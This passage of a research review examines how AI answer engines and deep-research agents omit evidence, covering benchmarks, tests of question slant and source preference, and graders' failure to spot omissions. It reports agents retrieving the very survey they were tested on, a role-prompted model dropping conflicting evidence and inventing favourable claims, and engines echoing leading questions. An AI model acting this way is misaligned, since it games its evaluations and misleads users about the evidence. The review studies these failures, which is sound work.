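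Omissions can occur even after an answer is written. One of Zendel and colleagues' systems searched 12 times and drafted 922 words for a narrative about complying with rules on AI in hiring. In a final review, the model was told to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. It returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted that as the whole report. Coverage was zero, although the search had worked and the remaining sentence had its citation.

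### Reference lists from expert surveys

Making a list of facts takes hours per question. Researchers can instead use the reference list of a published survey article as the standard, since experts have already chosen those sources. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to "deep research" products, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

The researchers selected 100 peer-reviewed surveys and used a language model to turn each one into a research request. Some requests were a single sentence, while others specified the subtopics and methods to cover. Each gave a cutoff date so that the OpenAI and Google products being tested would not cite papers published after the survey. The researchers collected the products' reports in July 2025 and compared the references with those in the surveys, which averaged 153 references each.

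| | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| References per report | 9.9 | 32.4 |
| Share of its references that the survey also cites | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of the survey's references that it found (recall) | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Cited statements that match their source | 78.9% | 72.9% |

The recall figures look disastrous, but much of the shortfall comes from the length of the lists. A report with 9.89 references could find at most this share of 153:

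9.89 / 153 ≈ 6.5%

OpenAI's product reached about half of its maximum possible recall. Gemini's reports reached about a sixth of theirs, which was 32.42/153, or about 21%. Gemini's reports had more than three times as many references as OpenAI's, but their recall was barely higher. Li and colleagues treat recall as secondary because many of a survey's references support the same or overlapping statements.

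Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, addressed part of this problem by separating important references from those that a writer could omit or replace with another source. They gave each system the abstract of a recent computer-science paper and asked it to write the related-work section. The 63 human-written sections used as the standard cited an average of 23 sources each. OpenAI's product found 18.7% of the important references. The shorter, filtered lists probably account for much of the difference from the 3.3% in *ReportBench*.

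Patel and colleagues also extracted a list of essential facts from each human-written section. OpenAI's product covered 39.2% of these facts, about twice its score for references, but the scores are not directly comparable because the two lists contain different items. The product may have scored higher on facts because it found some of them in sources that the human writers had not cited. If so, counting missing references would exaggerate how much evidence was missing from the text.

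Reference lists also leak easily, because a product that finds the original survey can copy its references instead of searching for them. *TaxoBench* (2026), a later benchmark, tested seven deep-research agents on 72 surveys. The agents retrieved the survey they were being tested on 119 times in 504 runs, and Qwen accounted for 77 of these. The weakest agents did this most, so copying probably doesn't explain the best scores. Li and colleagues saw models ignore the cutoff date and go straight to the original survey, so they added an instruction not to cite it, but an agent could follow that instruction and still read the survey's reference list.

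### Trials in a systematic review

A systematic review is the natural standard for a medical question. Reviewers decide in advance which studies are eligible, search several databases, screen the results and list every trial they include. A researcher could put the review's question to a tool such as Elicit, Consensus or a deep-research product and calculate what share of the included trials appear in its answer. The rest of this section explains the design and gives no results for particular tools.

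A systematic review's main advantage over a survey's reference list is that the reviewers have explained what counts as relevant. A survey may cite a paper for background, for a definition or out of courtesy, whereas a systematic review includes a trial because it met stated criteria. The reviewers also extract each trial's results, which gives researchers most of what they need to compare coverage of favourable and unfavourable trials.

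The researcher should count trials rather than papers, because one trial can produce several publications and any of them might report the main result. The researcher also has to exclude trials that appeared after the review's last search and check whether the tool found the review itself. Finding the review would be a good outcome for an ordinary user, but it is leakage if the purpose is to test the tool's own search.

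Trials also differ in size. Suppose a review includes four trials with 50 participants each and one with 5,000. A tool that misses only the large trial has 80% coverage but leaves out 96% of the participants. Weighting each trial by its contribution to the review's overall estimate would make the score reflect this loss.

Studies of how well AI screens papers are narrower, because they start with a set of candidate papers that someone has already collected. In an early example from 2006, mentioned in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), Cohen and colleagues used references from 15 systematic reviews of drugs to test whether software could reduce screening work while still finding most of the relevant papers. High recall in such a test doesn't show whether a tool would have found the papers on the open web.

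### Errors in the standard

A list of facts is complete only relative to the search that produced it. TREC's assessors work from the documents they have judged, so their list omits any fact that appears only in an unjudged document. A system that found and reported that fact would get no credit for it.

Researchers can also be wrong about what a document contains. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) uses a version of the 2024 TREC data in which a language model decided which documents contained which facts. Compared with human assessment, the model found about 90% of the true links, but only about 69% of the links it made were correct. A researcher who relied on those links to locate omissions could blame a system for omitting a fact that it had never retrieved.

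A more worrying problem is that experts may choose the references in their lists selectively. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, cite a 2013 study by Jannot and colleagues, which found that medical researchers were more likely to cite statistically significant results. This can make treatments seem more effective than they are. An AI system with the same bias could score well against an expert's list because of that bias.

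In an invented case, 12 equally good studies test a treatment, and six find a benefit while six find none. An expert survey cites all six positive studies but only two of the null ones. System A cites the six positive studies. System B cites three positive and three null studies, and the survey cites one of those three null studies.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and null studies cited | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
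| References that match the survey | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Share of the survey's references found | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Share of all 12 studies found | 50% | 50% |

The two systems found the same number of studies, but B gives a much fairer picture of the evidence. A still ranks first on both measures when the systems are scored against the survey's reference list, and two of B's null studies count as mistakes. A benchmark built from such surveys would give higher scores for the selective citation it should detect.

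Bornmann and Leibel distinguish this bias from noise, which is variation between authors with no consistent direction. Two experts writing on the same subject will choose somewhat different references, and Patel and colleagues accept that a human-written section provides only one reasonable set among many. Noise lowers every system's recall without favouring either side. Researchers could measure it by having two experts compile lists independently and scoring one list against the other. If the second expert found only 40% of the first expert's references, a tool that found 30% would look much better.

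Many references are also inessential. In a survey of researchers that Bornmann and Leibel describe, 54% of 17,154 randomly chosen citations had little or no influence on the authors who made them. If the same were true of the surveys in *ReportBench*, only about 70 of the 153 references would have mattered. OpenAI's product could still have found at most 14% of those (9.89/70). This is only a rough adjustment, since a source that didn't influence the author may still be useful to a reader.

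Duplication can make a list of documents even more misleading. Irankhah and colleagues' retrieval system found only 11.8% of the relevant documents, yet the documents it retrieved scored 0.910 for the listed facts. The first figure covers 82 narratives and the second covers 25 of them, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Many documents repeated the same facts, so missing most of the documents had little effect on the score for facts. This reasoning doesn't apply to a tool that finds 12% of the trials in a systematic review, because each trial is separate evidence even when its conclusion is the same as another's.

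Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers to the same narrative tended to have higher coverage. The correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 for the lists that people wrote from intuition and 0.72 for the automatic ones. Length may not be the cause, because the longer answers came from different systems. But a coverage score doesn't penalise padding, so a developer could try to raise it by making answers longer. Checking whether every claim is supported creates an incentive to make answers shorter.

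People sometimes prefer a less complete answer. On a narrative about school safety, one system in Zendel and colleagues' study covered 75% of the vital facts and another only 25%. When assessors compared each report with other systems' answers, they preferred the less complete one 13 times out of 14, while the more complete one won six comparisons, lost six and tied two. The system that wrote the less complete report was also preferred more often than the other on 13 of the 17 narratives in that batch. Its reports were easier to read, but the researchers could not establish that this was the reason. The assessors either didn't notice the missing facts or didn't think they were worth the extra reading.

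### Which side the missing evidence supports

TREC classifies missing facts by importance, and Patel and colleagues do the same with references. Li and colleagues record only whether a reference matches. None of these scores indicates whether a missing item supports or opposes the answer's conclusion, so they cannot distinguish selective omission from an incomplete search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) audits deep-research agents for bias in how they select evidence.

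Lahlou and colleagues show that the selection of papers can change a review's orientation. They assembled 280 papers on changing food systems, a subject they know well, and compared a language model's selection of the best papers with their own. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. The same model then wrote a review from each selection, using the same prompt. The review based on the model's selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The review based on the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and addressed power. The researchers had not asked for either orientation.

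The experiment covers only one topic, however, and the researchers who judged the results had also chosen one set of papers, so their selection is not a neutral standard. The 20% overlap could have arisen because the model neglected critical work or because the researchers favoured it.

A systematic review would allow a clearer test because it lists the evidence on both sides. In a hypothetical case, a review includes 20 trials, of which 12 found a benefit and eight did not. An AI tool reports nine of the favourable trials and two of the others:

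Overall coverage: 11/20 = 55%

Coverage of favourable trials: 9/12 = 75%

Coverage of the others: 2/8 = 25%

If the tool had picked its 11 trials at random, it would have included two or fewer of the unfavourable ones about 4% of the time. A firm conclusion would require many different questions, as it would with logs of retrieved pages. The calculation needs only one more label per trial than an ordinary coverage score. TREC could add a similar label to its facts for disputed questions. Each list has about 14 facts, so labelling them would take little time compared with the hour assessors already spend editing the list.

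Unequal coverage would show that the omissions favoured one side, but not why, because trials that found no benefit may also appear in less prominent journals or have shorter abstracts.

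## Experiments that change the question or the evidence

If an AI tool reports favourable trials more often than unfavourable ones, the cause could be the trials' results or something else, such as longer abstracts. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can rewrite an abstract that reports a benefit so that it reports none, change nothing else, and compare how often the tool mentions the trial with each version over many runs. If the tool mentions it more often with the original abstract, the result itself is the cause.

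Researchers can change the slant of the question or the model's instructions in the same way. They also need a baseline in which they give the model the same input twice, because a language model's answers vary even when the input stays the same.

Most experimenters supply the documents themselves, since they can't edit the pages that ChatGPT will find. This lets them identify a cause, but makes it harder to tell whether a deployed engine, which chooses its own pages, would behave the same way.

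### Leading questions put to deployed engines

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested deployed products with 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The questions were leading. One example was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers added 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and reported results as of 27 August 2025.

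A language model split each answer into statements. For the debate questions, it also sorted the statements into those that agreed with the question's slant, those that disagreed and those that did neither. Four of the study's eight measures are:

- **One-sided answers:** the share of answers to debate questions that don't contain both an agreeing and a disagreeing statement.
- **Overconfident answers:** the share that are one-sided and also get the top score for confident language.
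- **Uncited sources:** the share of listed sources that the text never cites.
- **Citation thoroughness:** the number of correct citations divided by the number the answer could have given. If the listed sources support an answer's statements in ten places and the answer cites four of them, thoroughness is 40%.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Uncited sources | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
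| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 57.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 51.7% | 17.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 13.2% |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions, and nearly always in very confident language.

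GPT-5's deep research cited every source it listed and had the highest thoroughness score, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. Thoroughness, like citation recall and precision, doesn't measure whether an answer leaves out an argument. The GPT-5 figures also need checking. Its thoroughness score of 87.5% is repeated for two other measures, and its share of unsupported statements is 12.5%, which is an odd coincidence for averages over hundreds of answers.

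The measure of one-sidedness partly reflects answer length, because a single dissenting statement was enough for an answer to count as two-sided. GPT-5's deep research averaged about 142 statements per answer, while Gemini and Copilot, which had the highest rates of one-sidedness, averaged only about three and five statements relevant to the question. The measure also doesn't show whether an engine agreed with the user, because an answer would count as one-sided even if it rejected the question's premise throughout or contained only neutral statements.

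A one-sided answer to these questions may also be reasonable, since someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has asked for reasons on one side and may already know the other. However, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues based their standard on an earlier usability study in which participants complained that answers to opinionated questions lacked a range of viewpoints.

The results don't show how much the slant of the question mattered, because the study scores leading questions without systematically comparing opposite versions of them. It gives one such pair as an example. GPT-5's deep research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it. When asked why we should not, it argued against a ban and cited a university where 8.5% more plastic bottles entered the waste stream after one. Both answers matched the slant of the question, but one pair can't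 show how often this happens. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) has a more suitable design, although it covers ordinary news search. Its researchers worded each of 57 ProCon topics in left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral terms and compared the headlines.

### Opposite questions about the same trials

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared answers to opposite questions while keeping the medical evidence the same. They wrote pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", based on 368 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous reviews of treatments. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the abstracts of a review's trials and had to answer in 150 words, citing a source for each fact. Reviews in the wider collection averaged about five trials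 each.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then recorded whether each answer said that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect. The researchers compared the rate of agreement between answers to opposite questions with the rate between two answers to the same positive question.

| | Same question twice | Opposite questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
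| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |

Answers to opposite questions disagreed 28.0% of the time, but the baseline rate for answers to the same question was 23.8%, so most of the disagreement cannot be attributed to the wording. The additional disagreement was small but statistically significant. It was larger in conversations, where the user mentioned testimonials and eventually thanked the model for its advice to take or avoid the treatment.

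The baseline covers only the positive questions. If a question such as "How ineffective is X for Y?" makes a model's answers less stable, agreement would fall even if the answers didn't lean towards either side. Asking each negative question twice would test this.

The models cited almost the same trials however the researchers worded the question. Compared with the baseline, the overlap between two answers' citations fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. An audit that checked only which trials an answer cited would have missed the change in its conclusion. The overlap in the numbers quoted fell slightly more for most models, and by 0.08 for Claude. Yun and colleagues consider these differences negligible, but the wording may have had a small effect on which results the models took from the same abstracts. A model given about five short abstracts has little need to leave a trial out,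 but it would have to be more selective with 20 web pages.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) provides evidence that answers move towards the user's assumption, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. It used health questions with known answers. Models were most often right when the question assumed the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed the wrong one. This order was the same across models and question sets, whether the models received one document or several.

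### A model given a corporate role

Telling a model whose interests to favour may also change the evidence it reports. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system to help residents examine proposals for data centres. It retrieves company reports, public comments and local statistics, and a small model, GPT-4o mini, writes the answers. Users can also ask for a response from an "Environmental Advocate" or a "Corporate Executive", both played by the model using the same retrieved evidence. In the executive role, it is instructed to favour investment, growth and timely construction, and to argue that engineering and regulation can manage people's concerns.

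The researchers divided 12 questions into 27 sub-questions and counted how many of these each version of the system answered with the expected kind of evidence. They also checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the claims.

| Role | Sub-questions answered | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 27 (100%) | 98.8% |
| Environmental Advocate | 27 of 27 (100%) | 100% |
| Corporate Executive | 23 of 27 (85.2%) | 90.9% |
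| Advocate, then executive | 27 of 27 (100%) | 96.2% |
| Executive, then advocate | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 95.3% |

According to Pačes-Wiles and colleagues, the executive left out retrieved evidence that conflicted with its assigned priorities. A stricter automatic grader scored its coverage at 81.5%. The executive also invented some favourable evidence, such as a claim that data centres use "recycled water for cooling".

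This looks like selective omission, but the sample is very small. The coverage result depends on four sub-questions that the model answered without a role and missed as the executive. If the role had no effect, and each of the four differences were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going the same way would be:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because several missed sub-questions could come from the same answer.

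The instructions also told the model which side to argue, so it's not surprising that it played down evidence for the other side. Both roles were told to keep their factual claims consistent with the shared evidence, but this did not prevent the omissions. Ordinary users don't give an answer engine a side to argue, so the result is more relevant to a company that uses a chatbot to promote its own projects.

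Two of the three themes in the test (water, and energy and air pollution) are subjects an environmental advocate has every reason to discuss, so the Environmental Advocate's better result doesn't show that this role is generally safer. A test with more questions about jobs and tax revenue might show omissions by the advocate.

### When documents conflict

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early experiment on how models choose between conflicting web pages. They used GPT-4 to write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They then gave a model one paragraph that answered yes and one that answered no, and the model had to answer using only those two. They paired each paragraph with at least five from the opposing side and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's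 win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the same answer as the paragraph.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs that answered yes. Adding "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, substantially raised a paragraph's win rate, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the paragraph.

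The models tested, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are now old, so their particular preferences may not apply to current engines. The result still shows how a model could favor a blog post that repeats the user's question in its title over a trial report with better evidence but a technical title.

Because the model had to say yes or no, it also could not report both sides. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) instead scores whether a model responds appropriately to the type of conflict in its search results. When the results contained conflicting opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately 36.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 73.3% with what the researchers call a pipeline. When there was no conflict, its score was slightly lower with the pipeline, at 74.7% compared with 78.4%. A model that handles disagreement badly in a laboratory test might therefore do much better in a product that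 gives it different instructions.

A model may also decide between conflicting documents by looking at who published them. To isolate this effect, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the publishers. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, so a model couldn't know from training which was right. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability that the model would choose the first table's answer, A:

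source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

For example, if naming the sources raised this probability from 50% to 65%, the preference for the first table's source would be 15 percentage points.

All 13 open-weight models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. This order is often sensible, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse it. On the web, where many sites may publish the same press release, an engine could treat the copies as independent confirmation.

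Nothing in the evidence indicated which fact was right, yet most models rarely chose the option "Can't be answered". One version of OLMo-2 gave it a probability of only 0.2%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave it 59.4% when the tables had no sources and 45.8% when they did.

### The name on the page

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models with articles from real news outlets. The articles covered 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each event. Each model chose one of the three articles about an event. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

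Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it appeared under one of those outlets' names. Smaller models generally had weaker preferences. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

This is one possible reason Yang found many more citations of left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. However, several of the twelve models were small or old, and choosing one article forces a model to leave out the other two. An engine that can cite all three might show a much weaker preference.

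A preference for a source can also be reasonable. In another test, Khan and colleagues attached different journals' names to research papers with equivalent content. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. A journal's reputation in its own field is some evidence of a paper's quality, so a model that ignored it could cite weaker papers.

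In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models run their own web searches, which came closer to the conditions of a deployed engine. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model could select several or search again. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

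For the four most common websites in each category, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website showed a statistically significant preference for or against the website. Models selected results from a typical preferred website 15 percentage points more often than those from an average website, and results from a typical avoided website 18 points less often. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

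The preferences could outweigh a better match to the request. Song and colleagues examined pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one.

| Website of the worse result | Website of the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

These comparisons don't prove that a website's name causes the preference, because one website may also provide clearer descriptions than another. The researchers therefore put different websites' names on the same results. In every model and category, a result did better with a preferred website's name than with an avoided one's. Hiding the names weakened the preferences, so the names account for at least part of them.

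A trial could therefore be less likely to reach the user because of where it appears. This may be less of a problem for research papers than for shopping. Of the 20 most common websites in the searches for papers, a clear majority of models favoured 14 and disfavoured 3.

### From supplied documents to deployed engines

A slanted question can change which pages a deployed engine finds and what it writes about them. An experiment that supplies the documents measures only the second effect.

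Suppose that Y(q, D) is the share of the evidence against a treatment that an answer reports when the user asks question q and the engine has pages D. A positive question p leads the engine to pages Dₚ, and a negative question n leads it to pages Dₙ. The total effect of changing the question is:

Y(n, Dₙ) − Y(p, Dₚ) = [Y(n, Dₙ) − Y(n, Dₚ)] + [Y(n, Dₚ) − Y(p, Dₚ)]

The first bracket is the effect of finding different pages. The second is the effect of writing a different answer from the same pages. Here is an invented example:

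| Question | Pages | Evidence against the treatment reported |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Found with the positive question | 20% |
| Negative | Found with the positive question | 30% |
| Negative | Found with the negative question | 60% |

The total effect is 40 percentage points, of which 30 come from the search and 10 from the writing. An experiment that used only the first set of pages would measure only the 10 points from the writing.

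The slant of a query can change what ordinary search engines return. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) examined Google and Bing before the 2024 US elections and found that Republican queries returned fewer left-leaning sources, but did not find the opposite pattern for Democratic queries. An answer engine could weaken or strengthen this effect when it rewrites the question, so the overall effect in a deployed engine could be larger or smaller than the one Yun and colleagues measured. They also warn that patients' ordinary wording might lead an engine to different documents.

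These experiments provide good evidence that models respond to the slant of a question and the name of a source. It is reasonable to expect deployed engines to do so too, but the size of the effect could be very different. Song and colleagues' experiment is the best guide to how source names affect selection from real search results, although their models selected items instead of writing answers to disputed questions. The preferences that Wan and colleagues found are a weaker guide because the models were older and saw only two paragraphs at a time.

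*DeepTRACE* has the opposite limitation, since it tests real products but doesn't isolate the effect of the question's wording. Researchers could extend it by asking each of its 168 debate questions in both directions and in neutral terms, several times on the same day. They would count the evidence for each side in the answers, as well as checking whether both sides appear.

For engines that provide logs, the researchers could also take the pages retrieved for each version of the question and give them to the same model, with each version in turn, through its developer interface. This would estimate the two brackets separately, but only approximately, because the developer interface can behave differently from the public product, as Jiang and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

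## Whether readers and automatic graders notice missing evidence

Readers can catch a false citation by opening the link, but they will notice that an answer left out a relevant trial only if they already know about the trial, find it elsewhere, or come across it on a page the answer cites for something else. Automatic graders have the same difficulty unless someone gives them the missing evidence. Developers also use ratings to choose between answers and to train models, so omissions that raters miss could affect the engines themselves.

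### What expert users noticed

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) reports a usability study of 21 people who had a PhD or were working towards one. *DeepTRACE* later based its standard for balanced answers on this study. In 90-minute sessions, each participant thought aloud while using Google and one of three answer engines (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity). They first asked technical questions from their own field, then debate questions such as "Why should zoos exist?", some matching their own opinion and some opposing it.

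| Complaint | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Answers lacked detail | 21 of 21 |
| Citations did not support the text | 21 of 21 |
| Answers to debate questions left out other viewpoints | 19 of 21 |
| Answers reported only part of what a source contained | 19 of 21 |
| Answers drew on too few sources | 19 of 21 |
| Engines listed sources that they did not use | 13 of 21 |

One participant thought an answer conformed to the question, although its sources "actually spoke about all the negatives and positives". Another saw a listed but uncited article that looked more reliable than the cited ones and asked why the engine had not used it. Perplexity displayed an average of five sources and cited 2.58 of them. YouChat cited every source it displayed, so only the 14 people who used the other two engines could have encountered unused sources, and nearly all of them complained about sources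 going unused.

These counts show how many people raised a complaint at least once. They don't measure what share of the omissions people noticed, which would require a list of what each answer had left out. The conditions also made omissions easier to notice, because the participants were experts, had Google's results for comparison and knew that the researchers wanted criticism. A debate question also makes it obvious that another side exists, whereas a patient who asks whether a treatment works may not know that three trials found no effect.

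Participants opened an average of 3.80 results on Google but only 0.76 to 1.29 sources on the answer engines, which offered fewer links. They also checked fewer sources when a question matched their own view (hovering over 1.08 and opening 0.48) than when it opposed their view (hovering over 2.95 and opening 1.72). The last two figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them. Because the engines often followed the slant of the question, participants checked least when an answer was likely to omit the arguments they knew least well.

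### Whether users prefer more citations

Liu and colleagues found that the engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the lowest citation precision. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, examined users' preferences with much more data. They ran the platform that supplied the conversations for Yang's study, and collected 12,652 votes between pairs of answers. They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each engine's strength from its wins and losses. Adding a feature such as the number of citations gives:

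log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (normalised difference in the feature)

A positive β means users tended to prefer the answer with more of the feature. The last column of the table converts β into the chance that users would prefer an answer with one more unit of the feature, on the study's normalised scale, over an otherwise evenly matched answer.

| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
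|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claim | Not significant | – |

Users favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. A language model classified the citations as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting, but for only about 800 conversations because of the cost. Contradicting citations may have been too rare for the study to detect an effect.

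Miroyan and colleagues make clear that the result is a correlation. An answer with many irrelevant citations might also contain more information or be better written, and users might have preferred it for those reasons. More citations didn't guarantee a win, since reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning but generally did better in the votes. The votes also partly reflect taste. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

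Comparing two answers can help users notice evidence that one includes and the other lacks, which they can't normally do. It doesn't help them notice a trial that both answers omit. Users' preference for longer answers could partly be a preference for more complete ones, but the study did not measure completeness, and Zendel and colleagues found a case in which assessors repeatedly preferred the report that covered fewer of the vital facts.

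### An interface that shows contrary excerpts

A better interface can help readers find evidence that an answer left out, if that evidence is on the cited pages. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2026) describes one built for a system that answers scientific questions from research papers. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the interface splits it into separate claims and counts the excerpts that support or contradict each one. These excerpts come from all the papers cited in the answer, not just those cited for that sentence. The reader can open an excerpt in the original paper and, if it cites earlier research, expand it to see passages from that research.

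Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, used this interface for one task and a chatbot loaded with the same papers for another. In each task, they had ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim, such as one about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas. They then rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. An outside PhD student graded the revisions without knowing which tool the participants had used.

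| Average grade for the revised claim | New interface | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specificity of the evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Quantity of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |

All the differences in the table except the last were statistically significant. Participants could therefore describe the evidence more accurately and specifically, but did not clearly include more of it.

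Participants rated the separation of supporting from contradicting excerpts 6.14 out of 7 for usefulness. With the chatbot, one explained, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective". However, only seven of the 15 filtered the list to see direct evidence against the claim. Six participants included evidence on both sides in their revisions after using the new interface, compared with two after using the chatbot. Readers who don't know that contrary evidence exists can see a count of it in the new interface, but the sample is too small to establish how much the interface helped with balance.

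After using the interface, participants also correctly answered 51.3% of questions about whether particular evidence had appeared in the sources, compared with 17.3% after using the chatbot. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured their interface, because they had chosen the items from the interface's list of evidence.

The interface starts from the papers cited in the answer, so it is affected by any bias in how the engine selected them. In the five-trial example, it could reveal the three null trials only if the papers on trials A and B discussed them. Expanding the references might then lead the reader to the null trials. The study did not test this, because none of the earlier research cited in its excerpts contradicted the claims. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest a future version could search for evidence on every side before showing the counts, which would also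 help when the engine had missed relevant evidence.

### Planted faults in research reports

Researchers can test an automatic grader by adding a fault to otherwise sound work and checking whether the score drops. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with deep-research agents. Its benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs, each consisting of an original and a version that a language model edited to add one fault. Two people checked that each edit introduced the intended fault and no other major one. A grader passed only if it scored the original higher. Ties counted as failures, so a pass rate below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing.

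The benchmark uses "evidence omission" for two faults. In 36 pairs, the agent's reasoning leaves out relevant evidence that its search had found. For example, one agent was researching how a stimulating environment affects inflammation in young and old mice. The original step summarised two sources that reported reduced inflammation. The edited step left out both findings and mentioned only that direct comparisons of the two age groups were lacking. In another 28 pairs, the final report states a conclusion without enough evidence for it, which is closer to an unsupported claim. A separate fault, "incomplete coverage", means that the report does not address part of the question.

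Wang and colleagues tested 14 models as graders. The table gives the best result for each group of faults, and the best model often differed between groups.

| Planted fault | Pairs | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning drops or invents evidence | 71 | 38.0% |
| Report covers too little or drifts off topic | 58 | 43.1% |
| Agent repeats searches without progress | 29 | 48.3% |
| Report is badly written | 30 | 50.0% |
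| Report has bad citations, bare claims or invented facts | 83 | 51.8% |
| Agent misattributes or invents what its sources contain | 54 | 51.9% |
| Agent reflects too little on its results | 40 | 57.5% |
| Search has wrong terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% |
| Report is incoherent | 29 | 65.5% |
| Agent uses the wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% |

The two groups with the lowest detection rates include dropped evidence and incomplete coverage. This suggests that graders find omissions especially hard to detect, but each group also includes another kind of fault. The best grader in the first row caught 27 of 71 faults. Because 36 of the 71 were omissions and the rest were inventions, it could have caught anywhere from none to 75% of the omissions. The paper gives separate rates for each kind of fault only in a chart, and only for two of the models.

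Graders did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for faults in reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% for faults in reports. Wang and colleagues report that scoring smaller pieces helped graders detect incomplete coverage and conclusions that lacked evidence. The graders still missed nearly half of the faults. They also had an advantage over ordinary users in detecting dropped evidence, because the record of the agent's work contained the search results.

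### Why graders miss omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave automatic graders the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes had lost a fact, and others contained an added or altered one. Across eight grader designs, the graders scored the flawed note below its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered a fact. When the researchers had removed one, the graders did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

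People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. But those physicians were trained reviewers of medical notes, and someone reading an AI Overview may not do as well.

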